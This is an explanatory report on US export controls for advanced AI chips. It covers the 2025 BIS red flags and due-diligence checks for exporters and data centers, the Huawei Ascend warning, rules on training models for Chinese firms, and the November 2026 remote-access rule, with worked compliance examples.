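# US guidance on AI chip diversion: red flags and due diligence for exporters and data centers

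## What BIS issued in May 2025 and what legal force it has

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on commercial goods and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. On 13 May 2025, it published three guidance documents about AI chips and China and announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip controls that companies would have had to follow from 15 May.

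BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine when a seller needs a license to send an item abroad. The EAR also apply after an item has left the United States. They cover reexports from one foreign country to another and in-country transfers, where an item gets a new user or use within one foreign country. Since October 2022, the EAR have restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of servers and other products that contain them. The restricted chips are those at or above the performance limits in entry 3A090.a of the control list. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) repeats the agency's reason for the restrictions, which is that China uses such chips to modernize its military and to design weapons, including nuclear ones.

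A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to cover the buyer's nationality as well as its location. From 17 November 2023, a seller needed a license to supply any company if it or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Sellers therefore needed a license to supply a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia.

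The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, went much further. It required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for low-risk sales. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, a law firm's summary from the following months, describes three tiers of countries with different levels of restriction. The rule also introduced the first controls on model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained AI model.

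The Trump administration objected that the AI Diffusion Rule burdened companies and treated dozens of friendly countries as second-tier. BIS announced in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), that its head, Jeffery Kessler, had told enforcement officials not to apply the rule. The bureau promised to issue a regulation formally rescinding the rule and, at some later date, a replacement.

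BIS released the three guidance documents with the press release. The industry guidance lists signs that a buyer may be planning diversion, which means moving a controlled item to a user, use or place without the required license. In the second, BIS warned that anyone using certain Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend, risks breaking US law. The third, a policy statement, describes when a company may need a license to supply chips or services for training AI models on behalf of Chinese companies.

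### Knowledge and red flags

As Morrison Foerster noted, none of these documents is a regulation. They add no license requirements to the EAR. Their legal force comes from the term "knowledge", on which many EAR duties depend. Some controls apply to almost any item once the seller knows that it will be used by a weapons program or a military intelligence agency. General Prohibition 10 bans dealing in an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or will occur in connection with it.

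Under BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, a person knows of a circumstance if they have positive knowledge that it exists or is substantially certain to occur, or if they have "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning the facts. The wording has been in the EAR since 1996. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a legal blog, traces the same standard to US anti-bribery law, where it covers companies that pay bribes through agents and ask no questions. In 2004, BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" test and dropping the phrase "high probability", but the current text has neither change.

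A red flag is any abnormal circumstance in a transaction that indicates an export may be going to an inappropriate end use, end user or destination. BIS has long published examples in a supplement to the EAR, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. Under the supplement, a seller that sees nothing abnormal may take the customer's word and has no duty to check it. Once a red flag appears, the seller must inquire and then reassess everything it has learned. If the facts explain the red flag, the sale may go ahead. Otherwise, the seller should drop the sale or put the matter to BIS, for example by applying for a license. A seller that proceeds anyway risks BIS treating it as having had knowledge.

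A document without binding force can still change a company's legal position. Suppose a server maker's customer cannot confirm that its data center has enough electricity to run the servers. Before May 2025, the server maker could have argued that it saw nothing suspicious in this. That argument is much harder to make now that BIS has named this as a red flag for diversion. The law on knowledge has not changed, and a red flag does not prove knowledge by itself, but BIS can now use the guidance as evidence of what a careful seller should have noticed. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) observed that all three documents rely on the "high probability" part of the definition of knowledge, and advised chip companies to expect enforcement cases based on it.

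Companies cannot avoid liability by deliberately keeping themselves uninformed. BIS calls this "self-blinding", and the supplement gives the example of a firm that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where a product will end up. BIS would usually treat such a policy as an aggravating factor in setting a penalty. A firm can also be liable for what a single employee knows, so a salesperson's unreported suspicion may count against the company.

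The penalties for violations include imprisonment, fines and the loss of export privileges. In its policy statement on model training, BIS (2025) also warned that it may add foreign parties to the Entity List for acting against US security interests, even if they have broken no rule. Exports to parties on this list need a license.

It is harder to predict how often BIS will use the knowledge standard. A December 2024 Senate report criticized the bureau for never having imposed significant penalties on companies that went ahead despite knowing there was a high probability of a violation. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High-Probability Knowledge Standard, Advisers Say* (2025) recounts that criticism and reports that BIS quoted the full definition of knowledge in a penalty order against the chip company Alpha and Omega, although the case did not rest on it. Michael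 Huneke, a lawyer at Hughes Hubbard, took this as a preview of the next enforcement action. His prediction is a guess based on the wording of one order, and his firm advises companies on this risk.

### A seller who asks and gets a plausible answer

Suppose a US company receives an order for several hundred AI servers from a data center business in Malaysia. The buyer bought no advanced AI chips before October 2022, which is one of the red flags in the industry guidance. When the seller asks about this, the buyer replies that it was founded in 2023 to serve regional banks, and names a Malaysian parent company.

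Under the supplement, the seller may proceed if the buyer's answer explains the red flag. A seller can ordinarily accept a customer's statements, but BIS makes an exception where red flags "oblige you to take verification steps". So the seller should at least check the company register and ask for evidence of the banking customers, and keep a record of what it finds. BIS does not say how much checking is enough. The 2004 proposal would have added a safe harbor protecting sellers from liability if they dealt with red flags in a set way, but sellers have no such protection today.

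If the answer to the seller's inquiry holds up but the servers still end up in China, the seller has a good defense against any charge that requires knowledge. The inquiry helps much less where a license is required regardless of what the seller knew. Some of the chip controls work this way, and in 2026 it emerged that the control on Chinese-owned companies abroad had become one of them.

### A rule that was in force but not enforced

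An agency normally has to issue a new regulation to repeal an old one. BIS had only announced that it would do so, and the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for the next eighteen months. In April 2026 the EAR still contained the rule's license requirements, exceptions and red flag about training models for foreign customers, but BIS was not applying any of them.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether this was proper. GAO answered in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision of 12 May 2026. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send every new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it takes effect, so that Congress can reject it. Commerce argued that it had issued the press release only to inform the public how it meant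 to use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed, holding that a decision to ignore a regulation for every company, with no further procedure to come, is itself a rule because it removes rights and duties. Commerce had weakened its case by telling GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

GAO concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. Its decision did not cover the three guidance documents. GAO's reasoning might also apply to them, though nobody has tested this. It cited earlier decisions that treated official letters as rules because the letters led companies to change their internal operations.

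Lawyers differed on how much exporters should worry. Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their sales against the unenforced rule. The government has five years to bring a case under the export control statute, so it could challenge a sale made in the summer of 2025 until the summer of 2030, during the next president's term. Pillsbury thought a company could argue in its defense that it had relied on the press release. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* treats the GAO decision as a procedural irregularity that changed nothing for companies following the older controls.

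### The guidance of 31 May 2026

BIS's May 2025 announcement left it unclear which older controls still applied. The law firm Miller & Chevalier told clients at the time, in its *Trade Compliance Flash*, that the rules would return to where they stood in December 2024. That would have included the license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. But for the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement from section 744.23 of the EAR, which deals with particular end users, into the new worldwide license requirement in section 742.6. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, the regulations had no separate clause to cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore. The requirement for the less sensitive chips in entry 3A090.b had stayed in section 744.23, so only the most powerful chips were in doubt.

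Exporters had asked whether BIS was still enforcing the 2023 headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips. BIS said yes on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. Its non-enforcement policy covered only what the AI Diffusion Rule had added, and the headquarters requirement predated that rule.

Whether there had been a gap in the meantime is disputed. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) described the guidance as closing a potential loophole that Commerce had opened. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the State Department under Biden, wrote in a post quoted in Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms* that Chinese companies had been buying the chips, "very likely at scale", and that the purchases had all been legal. Tom's Hardware's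 *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* relayed a claim that they had bought hundreds of thousands of chips, but NTD reported that the number was unclear.

The lawyers mostly agreed with BIS on the law. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says BIS closed an ambiguity, and Baker McKenzie's title calls the document a clarification. The trade lawyers in Liu's *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) also saw a clarification and expected limited effects, though China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of abusing export controls. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* agrees that the requirement had never lapsed, but concedes that "industry-wide confusion" could have led companies to violate it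 by accident.

The industry guidance of May 2025 supports the lawyers. On the day BIS suspended the AI Diffusion Rule, it listed as a red flag a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent the seller could not confirm was outside China. That advice would make little sense if the parent's location had just stopped mattering to BIS. McGuire also goes too far in calling these sales "legal", because section 742.6 covered them throughout. Still, a seller who read only the press release had reason to think that BIS would not enforce that section, and BIS took more than a year to say otherwise.

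The answer also made the requirement stricter. The 2023 version applied only when the seller had knowledge that the chips were for a Chinese-headquartered company. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* points out that section 742.6 has no such condition. The seller in the Malaysian example could therefore have asked every sensible question and still have broken the rules if the buyer's ultimate parent turned out to be in Shenzhen. BIS also left unclear what counts as an ultimate parent. Baker McKenzie noted that lawyers had wondered since 2023 whether a company can have more than one, and that BIS now used the plural in one place without explanation.

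BIS allowed "bona fide" data center operators that already held such chips to go on using and servicing them "until further notice", but it did not define "bona fide". Hogan Lovells and Baker McKenzie both read the permission as relief from General Prohibition 10, which might otherwise have made it an offense to keep the chips running. BIS also pointed companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig took as a hint to review the past year's sales.

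BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, when its interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. BIS stated in the new rule that it had never enforced the old one. The new rule also imposes controls on remote access to chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it deletes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights and several license exceptions. It keeps an exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips and the worldwide reach of the provision that brings foreign-made chips under the EAR when their makers used US technology.

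## Red flags and checks for buyers and data centers

The May 2025 industry guidance added eleven red flags for advanced AI chips to the general ones already in the EAR. Miller & Chevalier noted that chip makers and distributors would recognize many of them from earlier BIS guidance on keeping less advanced chips out of Russia and Iran. Dubious addresses and missing websites, for example, are familiar signs of a shell company, but BIS wrote the flags about buying history and data centers specifically for AI chips.

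### The eleven red flags

BIS considers it a red flag if a customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the chip controls began, or if it received some but bought significantly more afterward. BIS does not explain its reasoning, but a Chinese company that could no longer buy directly would have needed someone abroad to buy for it. That buyer could be a new company or an established one that suddenly needed more chips. A seller's records cover only its own sales, so it will usually have to ask the customer about purchases from other suppliers.

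Four more flags test whether the customer is a real business at a real address:

- The customer gives a residential address and no other place where it will use the chips. This counts only if the order is too large for personal use.
- The company has little or no presence online, or the English version of its website differs suspiciously from the version in another language.
- The supposed end user has no premises of its own, only a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company's address.
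- The customer shares an address, or has a similar one, with a party on the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the Entity List with other US lists of restricted parties. Sellers therefore have to compare addresses as well as names.

The headquarters flag matters most because whether a sale needs a license can depend on where the customer's ultimate parent is located. The flag applies when the seller cannot determine whether the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or when the customer refuses to say or answers incompletely. BIS put an unknown delivery or installation address under the same flag.

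A separate flag applies when the purchaser's own address is in a country for which the chips require a license. These countries include those under arms embargoes and others that raise national security or missile technology concerns. This flag is a reminder, since the seller can tell from the address alone that it needs a license.

BIS warns about shipments to final recipients whose business would have no use for a large number of AI chips, such as banks, mail centers, freight forwarders, logistics companies and non-electronics retailers. A freight forwarder may handle servers on their way to someone else, but the paperwork should not name it as the final recipient.

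The last two flags are about data centers and cloud providers, which rent out computing power. One arises when a data center does not or cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers. The chips may then be going somewhere else. The other arises when a cloud provider does not or cannot confirm that no user is headquartered in China. A Chinese company may then be using the chips over the internet without moving them.

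When BIS published the flag about cloud users, renting chips to Chinese companies was not in itself illegal. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS held that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014 and narrowed it only in November 2026. In 2025, a cloud provider with lawful Chinese customers could not honestly give the assurance, so its supplier had a red flag to resolve and had to find out what those customers did with the chips. A license could be necessary if they were training models for military intelligence or weapons programs.

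### Seven checks and a certificate

BIS also listed seven due diligence actions that companies "should take" for new customers and when evaluating cloud providers. They matter most outside Country Group A:1, which consists largely of US allies. For an existing customer that is not a cloud provider, BIS makes no such recommendation, but the seller must still inquire if a red flag appears. The seven actions are:

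1. Check when the customer was incorporated, and in particular whether this was after October 2022.
2. Examine its ownership to see whether it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.
3. Evaluate the end user and the end use, for example by asking whether the order fits the customer's line of business.
4. Before doing business, tell the customer that the chips are subject to the EAR and which destinations require a license.
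5. Before doing business, seek an end-user certificate that describes all the parties and the intended use. In it, the customer should promise not to pass the chips on for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.
6. Ask the data center to state in writing that the end user is allowed to operate there and that it has the infrastructure for that type of server.
7. Find out whether the data center can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced AI chips.

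BIS also calls it "a best practice" to visit the data center or have an independent certified auditor confirm the written statements. A visit is the check most likely to expose a data center that does not exist, but BIS does not list one among the steps every seller should take.

BIS suggests that the customer use the certificate to give its contact details, website, line of business and role in the sale. A new customer also supplies a copy of its business license. The customer states whether it will use, stock, resell or rent out the chips, and names the next buyer if it is reselling them. It also lists the delivery and installation addresses, the end user if known, and the location of the headquarters or ultimate parent of both customer and end user. It promises to comply with the EAR and to impose the same requirements on its own customers.

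In the certificate, a cloud provider also states that it is not giving access to the chips for training AI models on behalf of companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 (arms-embargoed) country. This statement covers more countries than the red flag about cloud users, which concerns only China, but it is limited to training, while the red flag covers any use of the chips. A provider that rented chips to a Chinese company to run a finished model could therefore sign the certificate truthfully and still raise the red flag.

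BIS tells exporters to review the answers for errors and mismatches, such as a phone number from a different country than the customer's supposed location. A refusal to sign part of the certificate may also be a red flag. Companies can keep using their own forms, since BIS says its suggestions are "not meant to replace" measures that a company has found to work.

### The 10-megawatt threshold

BIS says data centers of 10 megawatts or more deserve extra scrutiny because they may be able to provide enough chips to train AI models for companies in countries of concern. Nvidia lists a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts for its DGX H100 server, which contains eight H100 chips. Ten megawatts would power about 980 of these servers, or 7,840 chips, not counting the power needed for cooling. At four servers per rack, the usual density in Nvidia's *Electrical Specifications*, they would fill 245 racks.

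BIS's wording suggests that the 10 megawatts cover only the servers, but BIS does not state this. If they instead covered the whole site, and cooling and other equipment added 30 percent to the servers' consumption, a 10-megawatt site could run only about 750 servers, or 6,000 chips. The threshold will also correspond to more computing power as chips do more work per watt.

The threshold is of little use against smuggling, since a smuggler does not need a working data center. The telling sign of smuggling is a data center with too little power for the servers it has ordered. BIS worries about a large, well-powered site because it could train models for Chinese companies without any chips leaving the building.

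### One order worked through the list

Suppose a cloud company founded in 2024 orders 256 H100 servers, containing 2,048 chips, from a US server maker. It gives an office address in Kuala Lumpur and says it will install the servers in a hall it leases from a Malaysian data center operator. It does not name a parent company. The servers would draw up to 2.6 megawatts and fill 64 racks.

Four red flags arise from these facts. The last column of the table gives the evidence that a careful seller might reasonably want.

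| Red flag | What the seller should ask | What could clear it |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI chips before October 2022 | When was the company founded, and what does it need this many chips for? | An entry in the company register, and customer contracts or funding that fit the size of the order |
| Unknown ultimate parent | Who owns the company, up to the top of the chain, and where is the top company's headquarters? | Register extracts for each owner, ending with a parent outside Macau and the D:5 countries |
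| No confirmation of power, cooling and space | Can the hall run 256 servers, and may the customer operate there? | The lease and a signed statement from the hall's operator, preferably checked by a visit |
| No assurance about cloud users | Who will rent the chips, and how does the company check them? | A written assurance that no user has its headquarters in China, with an account of how the company verifies this |

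The seller's checks could turn up more red flags. The Kuala Lumpur office might be a virtual office, or share its address with a company on the Entity List. The Malaysian address was not a red flag by itself in 2025. Under the November 2026 rule, as Morrison Foerster explains, a seller needs a license for Malaysia with or without red flags, unless the buyer qualifies as a US-headquartered company, so the seller's findings would now go into a license application.

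Now suppose the lease shows that the hall has only 1.5 megawatts for servers. That is enough for 147 of them, but not for the other 109. The buyer may have a good explanation, such as a second hall that opens in six months. In that case the seller could ship the first 147 and hold the rest until it has seen the second lease. If the buyer cannot explain the difference, the seller has good reason to suspect that the other servers are going elsewhere, and should refuse the order or take it to BIS.

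Good answers about power and users do not make up for a buyer's failure to disclose its parent company. A signed statement that the parent is not Chinese would not be enough either, because the headquarters requirement applies regardless of what the seller knew. The seller should insist on the ownership records before it spends money on visiting the data hall.

### Weaknesses of the list

Any company founded since October 2022, however honest, raises the flag about buying history. An older customer raises a related flag if it has bought many more chips since then. After several years of rapid growth in AI, the two flags cover a large part of the market.

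A flag about buying history is weak evidence by itself, as an invented example shows. Of 100 orders, two are attempts at diversion. Both come from new companies, but so do 60 of the 98 honest orders. The flag therefore applies to 62 orders, of which 1 in 31 is an attempt at diversion, only slightly more than the 1 in 50 among all orders. If one of the two diverters and three of the 60 honest newcomers also refuse to name their parent company, one of those four orders is an attempt at diversion. The flag about buying history is therefore most useful as a reason to ask further questions, which an honest newcomer can usually answer easily. However, staff who see the same flag on most orders may start clearing it without checking.

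False statements are a more serious weakness, since someone who plans to smuggle chips will readily sign a false certificate. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), advised data centers not to take "false comfort" in self-certifications and to look for more reliable evidence. It considers end-use statements necessary but says they may not be enough to overcome a red flag. The firm also described a July 2025 settlement in which BIS imposed a $140 million penalty on an exporter that had "reason to know" of violations, the first penalty of its kind.

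An innocent customer may refuse to sign. Morgan Lewis noted that customers in China may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them. It suggested that each side instead promise to share the accurate information the other needs to comply with its own laws, though it admitted that this makes the contract less certain.

To catch false statements, BIS advises sellers to compare them with other facts and, ideally, to visit the site or send an auditor. These checks would expose a fictitious data center, but a real one could still move the servers out a month after the visit, and BIS did not recommend repeat inspections. The certificate still has some value because it commits the customer to specific addresses and owners that the seller can check, and it records what an honest seller was told.

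Resellers are the hardest problem. A chip often passes through a server maker, a distributor and a local reseller before it reaches a data center, and the original seller may deal only with the server maker. In BIS's suggested certificate, a reseller names its next customer, and any customer that is not the end user names the end user if "known". A distributor that buys for stock may not know its next customer or the end user, and is only supposed to estimate how likely it is to send the chips abroad or sell them within the country.

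BIS relies on each company to pass the requirements on to the next. Resellers outside the United States must also follow the EAR, so in principle someone is responsible for checking the buyer at every step. The ban on self-blinding still binds the original seller. But one careless company in the chain can let a diversion through. A server maker that sells through distributors could follow all seven recommendations for its own customers and never learn where its servers went.

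BIS called the list "non-exhaustive" and presented it as help for companies evaluating a sale. That is a fair answer to the complaint about newcomers, because honest buyers were never required to clear every flag. Because the list is not exhaustive, a company that clears all eleven flags but overlooks some other obvious sign of diversion can still be liable. Morgan Lewis conceded that data centers will often misjudge such risks, and recommended a written procedure so that they at least apply the same criteria each time.

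### The ownership flag in the Affiliates Rule

Four months later, BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, extended the Entity List's restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. Until then, the restrictions did not apply to a legally separate subsidiary of a listed company unless BIS listed it by name, so listed companies could get around them by setting up new firms.

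The Affiliates Rule also added a red flag to the EAR. A seller that knows a foreign party has a listed owner has "an affirmative duty" to determine how much that owner holds. If it cannot, it must obtain a license unless an exception applies. The 2025 guidance gives sellers more discretion by letting them decide whether the customer's answers about its parent are good enough. But the guidance's red flag applies whenever the customer's parent is unknown, while the rule's applies only when the seller knows of a listed owner. BIS can still hold a seller strictly liable under the rule if it didn't know of one.

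Suppose two companies on the Entity List own 30 and 25 percent of the cloud company in Kuala Lumpur. It is unclear whether either would count as its ultimate parent under the chip controls. Under the Affiliates Rule, the two holdings add up to 55 percent, so the Entity List's restrictions would apply. A significant holding below 50 percent, or shared board members, would still be a red flag.

The Affiliates Rule is suspended through 10 January 2027. BIS first suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Days before that year ended, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension without giving a reason. Until the rule returns, a legally separate subsidiary of a listed company is not subject to the Entity List's restrictions unless BIS has listed it too. A seller may have only indirect signs to go on,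 such as an address the subsidiary shares with its parent.

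## The warnings about Huawei chips and about training Chinese models

Even if every seller checked its buyers carefully, companies outside China could still buy Huawei's chips instead of American ones, and Chinese companies could still rent US chips in foreign data centers. BIS addressed both problems in its other two documents of 13 May 2025.

### The argument against Huawei's chips

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names three Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS calls the list illustrative and applies the same reasoning to any chip that meets the limits in entry 3A090 and comes from a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. It argued that General Prohibition 10 already covers these chips, in four steps:

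1. **The EAR probably apply to the chips.** The EAR cover some foreign-made products if their makers used certain US technology. BIS thinks it likely that Chinese designers used US software, that the factories used equipment based on US technology, or both.
2. **Making the chips probably required licenses.** The designer needed one to send the design files to the factory, and the factory needed another to send back the finished chips. A license could also be necessary if certain companies on the Entity List took part, and Huawei is one of them.
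3. **The companies probably did not have those licenses.** Unless they did, the chips are likely the product of one or more violations.
4. **Anyone who has read the warning knows this.** Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge under the EAR. General Prohibition 10 therefore bars that person from buying, selling, using, financing, storing, transporting or servicing the chips.

The first step depends on how the chips are made, which could change. If a Chinese company designed a chip with Chinese software and made it on Chinese equipment, BIS would find it much harder to show that the EAR applied. BIS has better information about the third step than any buyer because it issues the licenses, yet it wrote only that violations were likely.

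BIS had used the fourth step before. Peter Lichtenbaum, a lawyer at Covington & Burling who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) that BIS used to apply General Prohibition 10 mainly to companies that had reported their own illegal exports and needed permission to deal with the goods. In 2022, BIS began publishing a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia or Belarus in apparent violation of the EAR. After that, no company that serviced a listed plane could claim ignorance.

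BIS had firmer evidence for the aircraft list, since it could point to a particular plane and flight. For the Ascend chips, BIS names entire chip models and infers the violation from how the Chinese chip industry works.

### What a buyer can do

BIS tells anyone who plans to deal in such a chip to confirm with the supplier first that BIS authorized both the transfer of the production technology to the factory and the delivery of the chip from the factory. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) concludes that a company could in theory overcome the presumption this way but would find it hard in practice. A company also cannot rely on the EAR's license exceptions, because General Prohibition 10 requires a separate waiver.

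BIS made one exemption, which is that it will not act against someone who obtains a chip solely for technical analysis, such as destructive testing, to find out what an individual chip can do. A laboratory could therefore take apart a 910C, but a cloud company that ran customers' work on a few hundred of them as a trial could not safely rely on the exemption.

### From "anywhere in the world" to "risks"

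BIS first announced the guidance in stronger terms. According to The Japan Times, its original press release said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls. BIS soon replaced this with a warning about "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models. BIS kept the 13 May date on the revised version.

The new wording fits the legal argument better, because a chain of probabilities can support a warning but not a claim that every use of every Ascend chip is illegal. But the change gave companies little practical relief because the presumption remained. Crowell & Moring still told clients on 19 May that the guidance amounted to a prohibition for both US and foreign companies.

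China was not satisfied either. On 19 May, it accused the United States of undermining the agreement the two countries had just reached in Geneva to lower their tariffs. MLex's *China slams US chip export rules as 'discriminatory,' demands immediate correction* (2025) reports that the Ministry of Commerce acknowledged the new wording but still considered the measure just as discriminatory.

Two days later the ministry went further and warned that anyone who carried out the US restrictions, or helped to, could be breaking Chinese law. It mentioned the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). A multinational with a business in China could therefore risk a US penalty for using Ascend chips and a Chinese penalty for refusing to use them because of the US guidance.

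### How far the prohibition reaches

Few US companies were likely to equip a data center with Ascend chips, so for most of them the harder question is whether they may supply someone who does. Lichtenbaum reports that BIS officials told industry groups that most activities connected with such a chip could be a problem under General Prohibition 10. For example, the officials said a company would be liable if it exported any part that a third party then built into a server containing one of the chips. They also said a software company would be "servicing" the chip if it sent out updates that supported its use.

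Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear. General Prohibition 10 covers dealings in the item connected with the violation. A company that sells network cards to a server maker is dealing in network cards, which nobody made or exported illegally. BIS has a stronger case in the software example, because an update that keeps a chip working looks more like servicing it. Lichtenbaum asked BIS to publish its interpretation and reasoning. He suggested that, in the meantime, companies find out whether their customers use such chips and ask them to confirm that they comply with the EAR.

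Crowell & Moring points out that the restrictions apply even to a foreign company whose only connection to the United States is the US technology behind the chip. Fines are hard to collect from such a company, but BIS can cut it off from US exports.

Crowell & Moring expected more enforcement, particularly against foreign companies. In an article published three months after the guidance, Lichtenbaum described what officials had told industry but mentioned no case against anyone for using an Ascend chip.

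### Training AI models for Chinese companies

The third document concerns US chips that Chinese companies use through someone else. BIS (2025) lists three activities that may require a license when they help to train an AI model for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country:

- exporting, reexporting or transferring advanced AI chips to a cloud provider or anyone else who will use them for such training;
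- changing the end use or end user of chips that a cloud provider already has, so that they serve such training;
- supporting such training as a "U.S. person", for example by performing a contract or working as an employee.

In each case, the company or person must know about the training and know that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Crowell & Moring's opening summary leaves out the second condition, although the firm's detailed account includes it.

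The second condition makes the statement much narrower than its title suggests. A Malaysian cloud provider could train a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer without a license, but it would need one if the customer were a military intelligence agency. Most large models fall between these two cases, because a developer can sell the same general-purpose model to shops, ministries and the army. BIS does not explain what evidence would show a high probability of military use for such a model.

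Crowell & Moring compares BIS's threat to put law-abiding foreign companies on the Entity List to a secondary sanction, which penalizes foreigners for business that US law does not directly forbid.

BIS also described the policy statement too broadly in its press release, warning about using US chips for "training and inference" of Chinese models. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer users' questions. The policy statement covers only training, which it defines as feeding a model large amounts of data while an algorithm improves its performance.

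### Why renting was not exporting

BIS had to approach the problem indirectly because of its 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing, which followed from what it counted as an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, exports included shipping hardware abroad, sending software or source code abroad, and offering software for download there. BIS did not count it as an export when foreign users ran software on a US server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia sends in data and gets results back, while the chips stay in Malaysia.

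In 2025, BIS therefore targeted the supply of chips to the provider, changes in how the provider used the chips, and help from US persons, rather than the rental itself. It called the policy statement an update to its earlier opinions.

The result was still inconsistent, because a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license to buy a server but could rent the same server without one, unless a weapons program or military intelligence was involved. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill to extend the controls to remote access. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the bill passed the House. BIS acted by regulation in November 2026.

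### What the November 2026 rule changed

The November 2026 rule, which also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, requires a license to supply advanced AI chips when the supplier knows they will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives a large amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of computing power. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

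The rule also covers chips that a data center already has. If the data center starts supplying such companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

BIS requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to check their customers thoroughly, including for any direct or indirect ownership or control from Macau or a D:5 country. In 2025, it had only recommended such checks. The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS considers these systems less dangerous to national security.

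The table compares the 2025 statement with the remote access control in the new rule. In each case, a Malaysian data center that already has Nvidia H100 chips rents them to a Chinese company.

| What the Chinese company rents | Policy statement of May 2025 | Remote access control of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 chips to train a shopping assistant | No license | No license, since it is below the threshold |
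| 1,000 chips to train a shopping assistant | No license | License |
| 1,000 chips to run a finished chatbot | No license, since it covers only training | License |
| 1,000 chips for a commercial recommender system | No license | No license, since the rule excludes such systems |
| 100 chips to train a model that the data center knows is for military intelligence | License may be necessary | No license, but the older controls still apply |

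The rule also requires a license to send advanced AI chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS chose these countries because it saw a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. Buyers with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the seller reports the transactions. These reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

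### How much is 12 million TPP?

A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP, a national quota in the AI Diffusion Rule, with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which also comes to about 15,800 per chip.

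The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. These servers would draw just under one megawatt, about a tenth of the 10 megawatts at which the 2025 industry guidance recommends extra scrutiny.

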